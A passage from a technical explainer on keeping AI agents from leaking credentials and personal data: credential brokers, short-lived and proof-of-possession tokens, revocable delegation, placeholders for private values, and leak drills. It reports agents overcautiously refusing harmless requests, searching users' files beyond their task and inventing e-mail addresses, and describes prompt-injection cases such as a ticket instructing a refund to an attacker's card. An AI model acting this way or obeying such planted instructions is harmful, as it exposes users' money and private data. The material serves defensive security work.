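| Removed passages that a specially trained model marked as identifying | 35.1% |
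| Replaced identifying details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

Masking names and places, the usual method, helped least. The most successful model still named 85% of the people after masking. Adding false details worked best on average, but at least one configuration still succeeded on 99 of the 143 interviews, partly because some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details would also make a support ticket useless to an engineer diagnosing the problem.

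These rates are far higher than a company should expect for ordinary text, because everyone in the test had a public web page. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, which included people in other professions as well as scientists, they found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks. At that rate, 50,000 support tickets would still produce 1,700 matches. An attacker can also ask a model to rate its confidence and ignore the doubtful answers. For six configurations, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were right.

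The safest remedy is to treat the whole message as sensitive. The company can keep the customer's text in the vault and give other programs only the facts they need, such as the pump's model number and the error it displayed.

### The legal status of tokens without the vault

EU law calls tokenised records *pseudonymised* data, because nobody can attribute them to a person without additional information kept separately. They are still personal data for the company that has the vault, so the GDPR applies. Their status is harder to determine for a laboratory that receives them without the vault. In the summary of its pseudonymisation guidelines, the EDPB (2025) took the strict view that such data stays personal even when another party keeps the additional information.

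The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a more flexible view that September, in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent 1,104 comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Each comment had a random code, and only the board could link the codes to names. The board had also removed duplicates, so Deloitte couldn't tell whether one person or many had made the same comment. Five complaints followed because the board hadn't told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

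The court ruled that pseudonymised data isn't automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. It may not be personal for a recipient if two conditions hold:

1. the recipient can't undo the pseudonymisation;
2. the recipient can't identify the people in some other way, such as by comparing the data with other sources.

The second condition covers every means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The court excludes means that are illegal or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. In the test by Lermen and colleagues, an agent could attempt an identification for $1 to $4, which is hard to call disproportionate. A laboratory that receives only tokens and test results may well meet the condition, but one that also receives the customers' messages probably doesn't.

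The ruling didn't excuse the board from telling people about Deloitte. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), that duty depends on whether the data is personal for the organisation collecting it, at the time of collection. The medical-supplies company would therefore have to tell customers about the laboratory even if the laboratory couldn't identify them.

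The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines apply the ruling to other recipients.

| Who receives the tokenised records | Are they personal data for the recipient? |
|---|---|
| A contractor that analyses them on the company's instructions | Yes, because the company can identify the customers |
| An independent laboratory that can't identify anyone | Probably not |
| An independent laboratory that could hire someone to identify the customers | Yes, if it is reasonably likely to do so |
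| An insurer that gets them from the laboratory and can match them to its own files | Yes, and the transfer makes them personal for the laboratory too |

The EDPB says that the laboratory's contractual promise not to identify anyone doesn't count as a legal prohibition and should only supplement technical protection. The company should still include that promise in the contract. It should also require the laboratory to report any leak, because the GDPR doesn't oblige the laboratory to report one to anyone if the records aren't personal data for the laboratory.

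The vault's security can affect the legal status of tokens outside it. In one of the EDPB's examples, a media company shares data that only its own files could link to people, but criminals could intercept the data and probably break into the company's outdated servers. The data would then be personal from the criminals' perspective, so the company decides to improve its security before testing the data again.

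These rules may still change. The EDPB was taking comments on the anonymisation draft until 30 October 2026, and in February it was still working on the pseudonymisation guidelines, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026). The law firm SKW Schwarz says talks on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU law, have also covered the definition of personal data.

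Data that is anonymous today can also become personal as technology improves, so the EDPB advises organisations to repeat their assessments periodically. Wen and Li tested models on 143 interviews before any further editing. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, named 42% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, a more capable model from July 2026, named up to 95%.

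## Letting an agent use a credential it never sees

A *credential broker* is a trusted component that adds the real credential to an agent's request, so the agent never holds it. It protects an API key much as a token vault protects a diagnosis, by keeping it out of programs that don't need it. If the medical-supplies company had used a broker, its agent could still have looked up the failed payment, but the debugging log would have contained a meaningless placeholder instead of the key.

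### One request through a broker

Suppose the agent runs in a sandbox whose only route to the internet passes through the broker. To look up the payment:

1. The agent writes an ordinary request to the payment provider, with the placeholder "PAYMENT_KEY" where the key belongs.
2. The broker identifies the agent and checks the destination. If the request is going anywhere but the payment provider, the broker doesn't insert the key.
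3. The broker checks the action. This agent may read a payment but not refund one.
4. The broker fetches the real key from a secret store, swaps it for the placeholder and sends the request on.
5. The payment provider checks the key as usual and replies.
6. The broker removes the key from the reply if it appears there, logs the request under the key's name, and passes the reply to the agent.

Some brokers don't use placeholders. The agent just names a service, such as "payments", and the broker attaches the right credential.

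Requests to web services are normally encrypted, so the broker has to decrypt a request before it can insert the credential. Infisical sells a broker that does this with its own certificate authority, which the customer installs on the agent's machine. The agent then accepts the broker in place of the payment provider, and the broker opens a new encrypted connection to the provider. Anyone who stole that authority's private key could impersonate any website to the agent. Cloudflare (2026) limits this risk by creating a separate, temporary authority for each sandbox.

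The broker has to check replies because some servers repeat part of a request, for example in an error message. An attacker who controls the agent could also put the placeholder in a field for the customer's name, then ask the provider to read the name back. The broker can prevent this by inserting the key only in the header where the provider expects it. Searching replies is a weaker defence because a server might return the key in a different encoding. Hugging Face's plain search of its logs missed most of the stolen secrets for a similar reason.

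Sim, which makes software for building agents, replaces a credential's value in logs with the credential's name. This is more useful than "[REDACTED]" because an engineer can still see which credential failed or needs rotating.

A broker also makes rotation easier. The sandbox service E2B stores only a reference to each secret and looks up the current value whenever it forwards a matching request. The company running the agents can therefore switch them all to a new key with one change, without having to find every program that still uses the old one. It still has to revoke the old key at the payment provider.

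### Tokenizer and Deno Sandbox

Fly.io, a cloud hosting company, built a broker called Tokenizer to protect its own web application, not AI agents. The code dates from April 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Tokenizer*.

Fly.io's *Tokenized Tokens* describes Tokenizer, a proxy that holds a private key. When Fly.io gets a credential for an outside service, it encrypts the credential with the matching public key. The web application stores only the encrypted version, which it can't decrypt. To call the service, the application sends its request through Tokenizer, along with the encrypted credential and instructions for inserting it. Tokenizer decrypts the credential, puts it in the request and forwards the request to the service.

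An intruder who took over the application could try to make Tokenizer send a request to his own server, where he could read the decrypted credential. To prevent this, Fly.io can restrict each credential to a list of permitted hosts.

Fly.io's Tokenizer keeps no record of an encrypted credential that could be deleted to revoke it. If an encrypted credential leaks, the company presumably has to revoke the original at its issuer. Fly.io compares its method to payment tokens, but for revocation an encrypted credential is more like a data token made by encryption.

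Fly.io also wrote a companion program that obtains OAuth tokens and encrypts them before the web application receives them. Agents need something similar, because one of the skills that Chen and colleagues studied printed the access tokens it obtained.

Deno, which makes tools for running JavaScript, designed its sandbox for unreviewed code, including code written by language models. A program in the sandbox that looks for its API key finds a long random placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real key only when the program contacts a host approved for that key. If a prompt injection makes the program send the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker can't use it.

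Placeholders would also have helped against an attack in 2025. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by using AI tools installed there to search for them.

A key's list of hosts doesn't restrict the program's other traffic. By default, Deno lets a sandbox contact any server, so hijacked code could still send customer records to a stranger unless the owner sets a separate list of permitted destinations. Fly.io and Deno describe checks on where a request is going, not on what it does there, so the rule against refunds in the example would need another control.

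Anthropic rebuilt its agent-hosting service to keep credentials away from the agents. Previously, code written by its model Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the company didn't simply give the agent weaker credentials because that would have meant guessing what Claude couldn't do with them, and Claude keeps getting more capable. Anthropic now keeps OAuth tokens in a vault outside the sandbox, and a proxy fetches them when Claude calls a tool.

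Pluto Security tested this service and reports that its network controls held up. But the sandbox has full internet access by default, and Pluto Security considers changing that default the most important security step a customer can take.

### The Corvic test

Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's broker, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They ran code in its sandbox with access to one service at a time, first an economic database called FRED and then GitHub. Before each of 16 probes, they wrote down what should happen.

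| What the code tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Make an authenticated request to GitHub | It worked, although the code held no credential |
| Find a credential in 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations | It found none |
| Contact three websites that repeat back whatever they receive | None had received a credential |
| Contact OpenAI's API without a credential for it | OpenAI refused the request |
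| Get cloud credentials from two addresses that often supply them | Both attempts timed out |

All 16 probes gave the expected result. The successful GitHub request is important because the other results would look much the same in a sandbox with no internet connection.

The FRED connection failed because the broker put the key in a header instead of in the web address, where FRED expects it, so FRED rejected the request. No credential leaked. Kenney and colleagues had designed the test to score whether a connection worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure counted neither for nor against the broker's security. Somebody has to configure a broker correctly for each service to avoid such failures.

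The test did not cover two obvious ways the key could leak. First, a permitted server can reply with a *redirect*, which tells the sender to try another address. If the broker follows it with the key still attached, the key may reach a server that isn't permitted. Second, an attacker might have taken over the permitted server, which receives the real key with every request. The search for credentials could also have missed any in an unfamiliar format. The test shows that the broker avoids several simple leaks, but not that it would withstand a determined attacker. No one outside the company is publicly known to have repeated the test.

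### When the agent has to hold something

The broker has to know which agent is calling, so the agent's environment often needs a credential of its own. OpenAI gives one such environment a key that can only connect environments to its service. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the credential that identifies a program separate from the authority to act. The system should grant that authority only after checking the particular request, because otherwise anyone holding the identifying credential could do everything the program is allowed to do.

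The simplest ways to reduce the harm from a leak are to give the agent's credential a short life and a narrow scope. A short life helps only if the thief can't renew the credential, so the agent shouldn't also hold a refresh token.

An issuer can also limit how many times a credential works. South recommends this for agents because they act so quickly. An agent that makes one request a second can make 600 in ten minutes, but a 20-use limit would stop it, or a thief, well before then. An unexpected refusal can also reveal a theft, because someone else may have used part of the allowance. But the servers that accept the credential have to share one count. If four servers each count to 20 separately, a thief can get 80 uses.

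Another approach is to bind an access token to a private key that the thief doesn't have. *DPoP*, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, is an internet standard for doing this:

1. The program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the access token.
3. For each request, the program signs a short statement with its private key. The statement includes the address, the type of request, the time and a unique identifier.
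4. The server checks the signature, and checks that the public key matches the fingerprint in the token.

If the agent copies the token into a public log, a stranger can't use it because he can't sign new statements. The log may also contain an old signed statement, but it covers only one type of request to one address, and a careful server accepts it only once and only for a short time.

DPoP fails if the agent can read the file that holds the private key, because the key and the token can then leak together. In November 2026, Ganesan proposed keeping the keys in a security chip controlled by a separate program called the Agent Authenticator. The chip signs requests but never releases a key. Each service gets its own key, and the software that runs the agent supplies the service's address, so a hijacked model can't get a signature for one site and use it at another.

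Before the agent can use a key, a person signs a *mandate* that lists the permitted services and actions and sets an expiry date. Risky actions, such as publishing software, need the person's approval each time. The service also checks a counter that goes up with every signature. If the counter does not rise, someone may have copied the key, so the service revokes it.

Nobody has built the full design yet, so there are no measurements of how well it works. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked the chip for a signature. Malicious software with administrator rights could therefore use the key without copying it. People may also approve requests without reading them.

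### Two credentials in the leaked log

Suppose the medical-supplies company gives its agent either an administrator's key that the company replaces every 90 days, or an access token that lasts 10 minutes and can only read the payment record for one customer's ticket. The company issues the token at 8:57, and the agent posts its log at 9:00.

| | 90-day administrator's key | 10-minute access token |
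|---|---|---|
| What a stranger can read at 9:02 | The records of all 50,000 customers | One payment record |
| What he can change | Payments, settings and other people's access | Nothing |
| What he can do at 9:40 | The same as at 9:02 | Nothing, because the token expired at 9:07 |
| How long it works if nobody notices the leak | Up to 90 days | 7 more minutes |
| What the company has to do afterwards | Revoke and replace the key, look for keys he created, and find out what he read | Find out whether anyone read the record |

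The earlier model assumed that half of leaked keys are used within 5 minutes. If a 10-minute token leaks at a random moment in its life, the chance that it expires unused is

(5 / (10 ln 2)) × (1 − 2⁻²) ≈ 54%.

For the 90-day key, the chance was 0.006%. So a fast scanner still has nearly an even chance of using the token, and the short lifetime alone doesn't protect that payment record. The narrow scope helps more, because it protects everyone else's records even if the scanner uses the token before it expires. If the token also uses DPoP, the scanner can't read even that one record without the private key.

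### Cancelling authority that agents have passed on

An agent may hand part of its work to other agents. If it shares its own credential, they can do everything it can, so it should give each of them a narrower one.

One way is to ask the authorization server for a narrower access token each time. The server then knows about every token and can cancel them, but each request takes time. The alternative is to narrow a token offline, without contacting the issuer. Macaroons do this with an HMAC, a hash that mixes in a secret key. The issuer starts with a secret, *K*, and calculates:

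- *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier), which it gives to a coordinating agent;
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "ticket 4471 only"), which the coordinator calculates and gives to a second agent;
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "read only"), which the second agent calculates and gives to a third.

Each agent also passes on the identifier and the list of restrictions. A server that knows *K* repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches. The second agent can add restrictions but can't remove the limit to ticket 4471, because nobody can practically compute *s*₀ from *s*₁.

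The issuer has no record of *s*₁ or *s*₂, which makes them hard to cancel. Suppose the original token lasts until 17:00 and the company cancels the coordinator's authority at 10:30. If the server checks only the calculation and the expiry time, the third agent can keep reading the ticket for another six and a half hours. South calls revocation in such chains a largely unsolved problem.

The server can avoid this by looking up the original identifier at each request. Every narrower macaroon carries that identifier, so cancelling it revokes the whole chain. To cancel only the third agent's token, the company needs an identifier for that part of the chain too. Agents can therefore narrow tokens offline and the company can still revoke them quickly, as long as the server doesn't also check them offline.

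*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes this kind of lookup. In its example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000 for a holiday in Paris, and the coordinator lets a second agent reserve flights for up to $1,500. If the traveller cancels the coordinator's authority, the booking service follows the chain back, finds the cancellation and refuses the second agent. Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay added by the lookup is usually acceptable. Cancelling the authority can prevent new bookings, but it can't guarantee a refund for a ticket already bought.

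South also describes the Shared Signals Framework, a standard that services can use to notify each other of revocations almost immediately. Liu and colleagues showed that a service may not yet be enforcing a notice it has received. South therefore also recommends limiting the number of uses, which caps the damage when a notice arrives late. The limit has to cover the whole chain, or an agent with 20 uses left could give 20 to each of five others.

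### What a broker costs

Someone has to route all of an agent's traffic through the broker, make the agent trust the broker's certificates, and configure every service. Even routing the traffic can be awkward. In *Sprites + Tokenizer*, a Fly.io user who wanted to combine Tokenizer with a coding agent's sandbox had to ask whether the sandbox could reach Fly.io's internal network.

Security and uptime also come to depend on the broker. TRM Labs, which runs one, warns that a bug can leak a key, insert the wrong one or make the broker "fail open", letting through requests it should block. If the broker stops working, every agent that depends on it stops too.

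The broker is also an attractive target because it can reach many credentials. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 breach in which Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets customers had stored for their hosted applications. Hugging Face advised affected customers to rotate their credentials, although intruders may not have taken or used all of them. A company can reduce the risk by running separate brokers for unrelated systems and giving each one only the credentials it needs.

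Many services still offer nothing better than a static key. Agents often connect to tools and data through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Ganesan cites a 2025 analysis by the security company Astrix of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth. He also cites GitGuardian's count of 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117, or about 9%, were valid.

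A broker can partly make up for a service that accepts only static keys. South describes a gateway that accepts a modern access token from the agent and exchanges it for the static key. The agent's token can then last ten minutes and allow only a few actions, even if the key lasts for years. The service still accepts the key for every action the key permits, so a thief who steals it from the gateway isn't bound by the agent's limits. The service's log will also show the same key for every agent, so the company has to keep the gateway's records to find out which agent did what.

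### Misuse without the secret

An attacker who can control the agent may not need its credential. Suppose a ticket contains hidden instructions to refund €2,000 to the attacker's card. The agent requests the refund, the broker adds the real key, and the payment provider receives a valid request and sends the money.

In 2025, a malicious message in a public GitHub repository made an agent read private repositories and publish what it found, according to Ganesan. The agent's credential covered every repository its user could open. Restricting the agent to the one repository it was working on would have helped, but hiding the credential from it would not.

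Kenney and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own product. They scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, with a maximum of 25.

| Threat | Without the broker | With the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a credential into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| A document gives the agent hidden instructions | 25 | 12 |
| The agent's connection allows too much | 20 | 15 |

The researchers assigned these scores by judgement, not measurement. But the small improvement in the last row makes sense, because a broker that inserts a powerful key lets the agent do everything the key allows unless something else restricts the agent.

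The best answer is to check each action outside the model. The broker could allow refunds only to the card that made the original payment and only for the customer on the open ticket, and it could require a person's approval for refunds above €50. The hidden instructions would then fail even if the agent tried to follow them. DPoP wouldn't stop them. It proves that the request came from the right program, but Surapani and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove the program had a legitimate reason to send it.

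Keeping the key in the broker also makes an attack easier to end. If the agent had held the key, the attacker could have copied it and kept using it from his own computer after the company shut the agent down. With a broker, he has to keep working through the agent, so the company can cut him off by blocking the agent at the broker, though this can't recover money that is already gone. The broker's log also records what the agent requested.

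Rules for single actions don't catch every harmful combination. The company may have good reason to let its agent read a customer's medical details and reply to her ticket. If someone tricks the agent into putting her diagnosis in a public reply, each action may still pass its own check. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such combinations among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents. The broker could block the agent before its next reply, but anyone who had opened the ticket would already know the diagnosis. The company therefore also has to limit what data the agent can read and where it can send it.

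## Limiting what personal and confidential data an agent can leak

An agent is safest when it sees only data that can be revoked after a leak, such as tokens that stand in for the original information. A company can get close to this for some tasks, such as booking an appointment. Other tasks need the original information, so the company has to limit how much of it the agent sees and where the agent can send it.

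### Telling an agent to be discreet

The easiest precaution is to tell the agent not to reveal anything unnecessary. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 246 tasks on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum and the code-hosting site GitLab. Each task came with a chat, e-mail thread or note that also contained irrelevant private facts. In one task, the agent's comment on a proposed code change also mentioned someone's upcoming absence.

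Without special instructions, the agents leaked such facts in 10% to 46% of tasks, depending on the model. Privacy instructions with worked examples cut this to between 6% and 18%. They also lowered task completion by about 2 to 6 percentage points, mostly because the agents refused harmless requests. A model's answers about privacy were a poor predictor of its behavior. GPT-4o mini scored 89% when asked whether sharing the facts was acceptable, but it kept them private in only 54% of tasks.

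These models date from 2024, but newer ones have similar problems, so withholding the data from the model is safer than relying on the model not to leak it.

### Booking a medical appointment

Suppose Anna Keller asks an agent on her phone to book a check-up at Lakeside Clinic on Tuesday afternoon and pay the €20 deposit. The agent uses a language model in the cloud, and a trusted program on the phone controls which data the model receives.

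1. The trusted program replaces Anna's name, phone number and card number with NAME_1, PHONE_1 and CARD_1. It keeps a table of the originals on her phone.
2. The model reads the request with these placeholders, asks the clinic for free times and chooses 14:30.
3. The model writes a booking for NAME_1, with PHONE_1 and CARD_1.
4. The trusted program checks that the booking is going to the clinic and that the clinic may receive all three items. It restores the name and phone number, and replaces CARD_1 with a payment token that only the clinic can use.
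5. The clinic's confirmation repeats Anna's name and number. The program replaces them again before the model reads it.

*PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between the model and the user's device. In its example, a user has $1,234 in the bank, owes $1,000 in rent and wants to know how much will be left. The model returns the expression BALANCE minus RENT, and the device does the subtraction. Replacing the real amounts with realistic false ones would work badly here. If the model were given $1,500 and $980, it might answer $520, which the device couldn't convert into the correct $234.

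Realistic stand-ins work better for names in a letter. *SurrogateShield* (2026) gives an example in which software replaces the name Sarah Chen with Ashley Wise before a model drafts a letter to her landlord, then restores her name in the draft. However, the model still receives the landlord's real name.

The trusted program must also handle the model's mistakes. In *PromptGraph* (2026), the local software restores only placeholders that match its own table, so any that the model has altered or invented remain in the text. If this happens during Anna's booking, the program should stop and ask her. Otherwise, the clinic may receive "PHONE_2" instead of a phone number.

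### What a leak would then disclose

| What leaks | Without placeholders | With placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prompt | Anna's name, phone number, card number and appointment | Somebody has a check-up at Lakeside Clinic on Tuesday at 14:30 |
| The agent's memory | The same details, perhaps months later | The appointment, and placeholders that lead nowhere once the phone deletes its table |
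| A message to another agent | Whatever the first agent copied into it | The appointment and the placeholders |
| The clinic's records | Name, phone number, card number and appointment | Name, phone number, payment token and appointment |

Placeholders can't keep Anna's name from the clinic, which needs to know who is coming. They also don't hide the appointment from the model. If the clinic, Lakeside, treats only diabetes, a leaked prompt reveals that somebody has diabetes, and anyone who saw Anna arrive at 14:30 could work out who. The trusted program could replace the clinic's name too, but not if the model has to help her choose between clinics.

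Messages between agents deserve particular attention because users rarely see them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested 1,000 scenarios on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Private data that the task didn't require appeared in 27% of final answers, 47% of shared memories and 69% of messages between agents. In one medical workflow, a scheduling agent produced a harmless appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent. The study used older models and counted unneeded data in an internal message as a leak even if no outsider could read it, so the rates measure how far the data spread rather than how often it harmed anyone.

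### How well agents work with placeholders

An agent could also mask private values permanently, but the clinic can't book an appointment without the patient's name. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how much permanent masking reduces an agent's usefulness in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*. Their agent wrote small programs to answer questions about hospital records, using four earlier examples that contained patients' identifiers. The researchers checked whether the identifiers reached the company running the model.

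Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, ran a similar comparison with 200 file and software tasks on four models.

| Test | Real values | Permanent masking | Restorable placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: trials with a leak | 78.5% | 0% to 0.3% | 0.5% to 1% |
| Li and colleagues: attempts in which the program ran | 94.5% to 98% | 45% to 59% | 87.5% to 92% |
| Xia and Park: tasks completed | 93.5% to 100% | 2.5% | 89.5% to 100% |

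A program can run and still give a wrong answer. When Li and colleagues turned off only the step that restores the real values, one model's share of correct answers fell from 84% to 5%.

How much text a placeholder replaces also matters. When Li and colleagues replaced only the sensitive part of each field rather than all of it, correct answers rose from 52% to 84% with one model and from 6% to 77% with another, because the remaining text still showed how the earlier queries worked. But in a second test, based on shopping searches, replacing only parts of fields leaked protected search terms in 7% to 12% of trials, compared with under 1% for whole fields. Permanent masking leaked them in up to 23%, because the search results reintroduced the hidden terms. Anna's trusted program avoids this by replacing her details with placeholders again in the clinic's confirmation.

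Xia and Park's software keeps the parts of a value that an agent needs. It changes the file path "/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf" to "[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf", which still identifies the file as a PDF in a legal folder. With placeholders that gave only the type of value, 20.5% to 38.5% of tasks succeeded. If the new path leaks, it still reveals that a sensitive legal document exists. In a separate test, none of 852 planted credentials leaked. These tests used invented data, so the software may miss secrets in real company files.

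Placeholders are harder to use when an agent works from screenshots, because the same address may appear in full on one page and as "5th Ave." on the next. *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) links such fragments to one placeholder and lets the model request just the city. On 30 phone tasks that needed a placeholder, two models completed 17 and 20, compared with 8 and 7 when the software recognised only exact copies. Some private values still leaked, but fewer than with the closest earlier system.

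Most of these tests search for the private values themselves, sometimes in altered form, so they would miss a diagnosis that a reader could infer from the rest of the text.

### Tasks that need the content

Suppose Anna instead asks which of two painkillers is safer with her kidney disease. If the trusted program replaces "kidney disease" with DIAGNOSIS_1, the model can't answer. Similarly, if a lawyer asks a model to soften a penalty clause, placeholders can hide the names of the parties, but the model has to read the clause.

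*Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) gives some idea of how withholding private information affects performance. On a medical test, a large cloud model scored 38.7 without the private information, and a small local model scored 50.1 with it. Together they scored 66.4, but in one version of the method the cloud model saw each piece of text the two models chose, which could reveal private information.

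When a task needs personal or confidential data, the company should first try to give the agent fewer fields. If that isn't enough, it can give the agent an answer instead of the document, or process the document locally. To protect whatever the agent still sees, the company can restrict where the agent's output goes and require approval before publication.

### Giving the agent fewer fields

Agents often send far more data than a task requires. To check the weather for a user's trip to New York, an agent needs to send only the city, but it may send the name of a cancer hospital. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three older models 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. Between 81% and 88% of the models' tool calls contained unnecessary sensitive data, and privacy instructions reduced this only to 36% to 76%.

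Li and Xu then put a program between the agent and its tools to remove or generalise such details. It changes the hospital's address to "New York, NY" and gives a counselling session a generic calendar title. In 307 calls, this reduced exposure by 81% to 92% on their measure, which gives more weight to sensitive data and less trusted recipients. All the calls remained valid, but some may be less useful to the user, for example if three calendar entries are all called "Appointment".

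Agents that read screens can also receive only part of what is on the screen. In *Minim* (2026), a local program hides a login code that pops up while the agent is answering an e-mail. *CORE* (2025) reports that sending fewer parts of the screen to the cloud reduced exposure by 35% in one setting, with a 7% drop in task success.

Giving an agent fewer fields doesn't limit what it can leak if it can fetch the rest itself. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a short summary for each of four tasks, including a medical intake form, but left out one item that the form required. The agents could also open the user's other files or account pages. Many searched these for the missing item and read other private information in the process. The form then suggested that extra details would be helpful, and the agents often supplied them.

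Across three agent programs and models from 2025 and 2026, the agents disclosed an average of 39% of the details the researchers tracked about other people, such as relatives. For the user's own unneeded data, they averaged 36% on a score that combined how many kinds of data they disclosed and how sensitive it was. When an e-mail address was missing, some models made one up instead of searching for it.

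Instructions that named the permitted sources and fields stopped the leaks on the medical form, but agents then completed only about 30% of forms correctly, down from 42%. It worked better to have a separate model check each form just before submission and clear every optional field that the user's summary didn't support. In a test of three models, this check cut the disclosure score from 32.4% to 1.2%, and the success rate stayed at 65%. But the check always let required fields through, so a dishonest website could presumably get a user's diagnosis by making the diagnosis field required.

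The company can prevent the search by giving the agent no access to the other files. An earlier design, *AirGapAgent* (2024), uses the user's original request to decide which data is relevant before the agent talks to anyone else. A website then can't get the agent to fetch more. If a form needs another field, the agent has to ask the user.

### Sending an answer or working locally

Sometimes the agent needs a fact from a document but not the document itself. A program on Anna's phone can read her medical record and send the agent only the fact that she needs a 40-minute appointment, just as a token vault can return a yes or no without revealing the original value.

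The program should answer only a fixed set of questions from the agent, such as how long the appointment is. If the agent could ask anything, an attacker who controlled it could find out which of 300 diagnoses Anna has with nine yes-or-no questions that each halve the list, since nine answers can distinguish 2⁹ = 512 possibilities.

A local model could read Anna's diagnosis and answer the painkiller question itself, or it could ask a cloud model for help without revealing that she has the disease. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) is an early system that takes the second approach. One part rewrites the user's question to protect her privacy, and another combines the cloud model's reply with the original question (*Need to Know*, 2026). PAPILLON gave high-quality answers to 85.5% of questions while leaking 7.5% of the private information.

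A successor, *P2Skill* (2026), sent 15.6% of the marked identifiers to the cloud on the same set of questions. PAPILLON sent more than P2Skill in that study, so the 7.5% originally reported for PAPILLON seems to depend on the models and the counting method. The local model alone preserved answer quality more often than P2Skill did and sent nothing to the cloud, so a company may not need the cloud model for many ordinary questions.

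Harder tasks may fail without a cloud model. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes a phone agent that completed over 40% of the tasks in one test without the cloud. The agent normally uses a cloud model when it goes wrong, but a privacy monitor can block this if private information is present. The local model then has to recover by itself.

### Controlling where output goes

A local model can still put a diagnosis in a public ticket, so the company also has to restrict where the agent can write. Free text is the main danger. In tests by Zharmagambetov and colleagues, at least one model leaked private facts in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only 1 of the 26 for adding a product to a wish list.

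An agent that has read a customer's diagnosis could be limited to replying privately to that customer and filling in forms with fixed choices. The same restriction has to apply to any agent that receives its messages or reads its memory. Otherwise, the first agent can pass the diagnosis to another that can publish it.

The last safeguard is for a person to approve anything before the agent publishes it. Cheong and colleagues point out that this comes late, when the agent has already read the private files and the person sees a completed form that looks ready to send. They recommend supervising which sources the agent opens. Approval is still useful, since it can keep a log off a public page. The reviewer should see who will be able to read the text and which passages came from private records, because a problem is easy to miss in a 300-line log.

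### A design review

A company can review its agents to find out how much of what they see could be cancelled after a leak. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents by, among other things, their access to sensitive data and how long they remember it. It makes sense to start with agents that can open any private file and keep memories between sessions.

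For each item the agent can see, the reviewer writes down who can cancel it, how fast, what a stranger could still learn from the old value, and what could replace it. The review below covers the log that the medical-supplies company's agent posted.

| Item | Who can cancel it? | How fast? | What does the old value still tell? | What replaces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The payment provider | Seconds to minutes; the company should measure it | Nothing | A placeholder; a credential broker adds the key |
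| Session token | The shop | At once if the shop looks it up; otherwise perhaps only at expiry | Sometimes account details | A short-lived access token for this ticket only |
| Card number | The bank | Soon after someone reports the leak | Which bank she uses | A payment token that works only at this shop |
| Customer's name | Nobody | Never | Who she is | A data token |
| Diagnosis | Nobody | Never | All of it | Nothing; the agent doesn't need it |
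| Pricing formula | Nobody | Never | The company's margins and method | The price of this order |
| Note on the flaw | Nobody, but engineers can patch the flaw | As long as the patch takes | How the flaw works | Nothing; the agent doesn't need it |

The agent was investigating a failed payment, so it didn't need the diagnosis, the formula or the note. After these changes, the same accident would publish a placeholder, some tokens and credentials that the company can have cancelled, and the details of one order. The review should also have a row for the customer's message, which the company can keep in the token vault.

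The result would be different for an agent that advises customers on which products suit their condition, because it needs the diagnosis. The last column might then read "local model, private replies only", which would make a leak less likely.

### A drill

The times in the review are guesses until someone measures them. The company can measure them by deliberately leaking a harmless credential and a harmless data token.

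1. An engineer creates a credential for an empty test account, and a data token for an invented customer with an invented diagnosis, such as "Varnel's syndrome".
2. She puts the credential and the data token in a test ticket. The agent handles the ticket and posts its log on a test site that outsiders can't open.
3. A tester plays the stranger. He tries the credential every few seconds from several places, and asks the token vault for the diagnosis, using a test login that the vault accepts.
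4. He reports the leak through the company's public contact address. The staff on duty don't know about the drill and have to respond as usual.

Suppose the drill goes like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent posts the log |
| 10:02 | The tester retrieves the invented diagnosis |
| 10:05 | The tester reports the leak |
| 10:25 | An engineer on duty reads the report |
| 10:30 | She cancels the data token, which stops working within seconds, and orders the credential's revocation |
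| 10:46 | The credential works for the last time |

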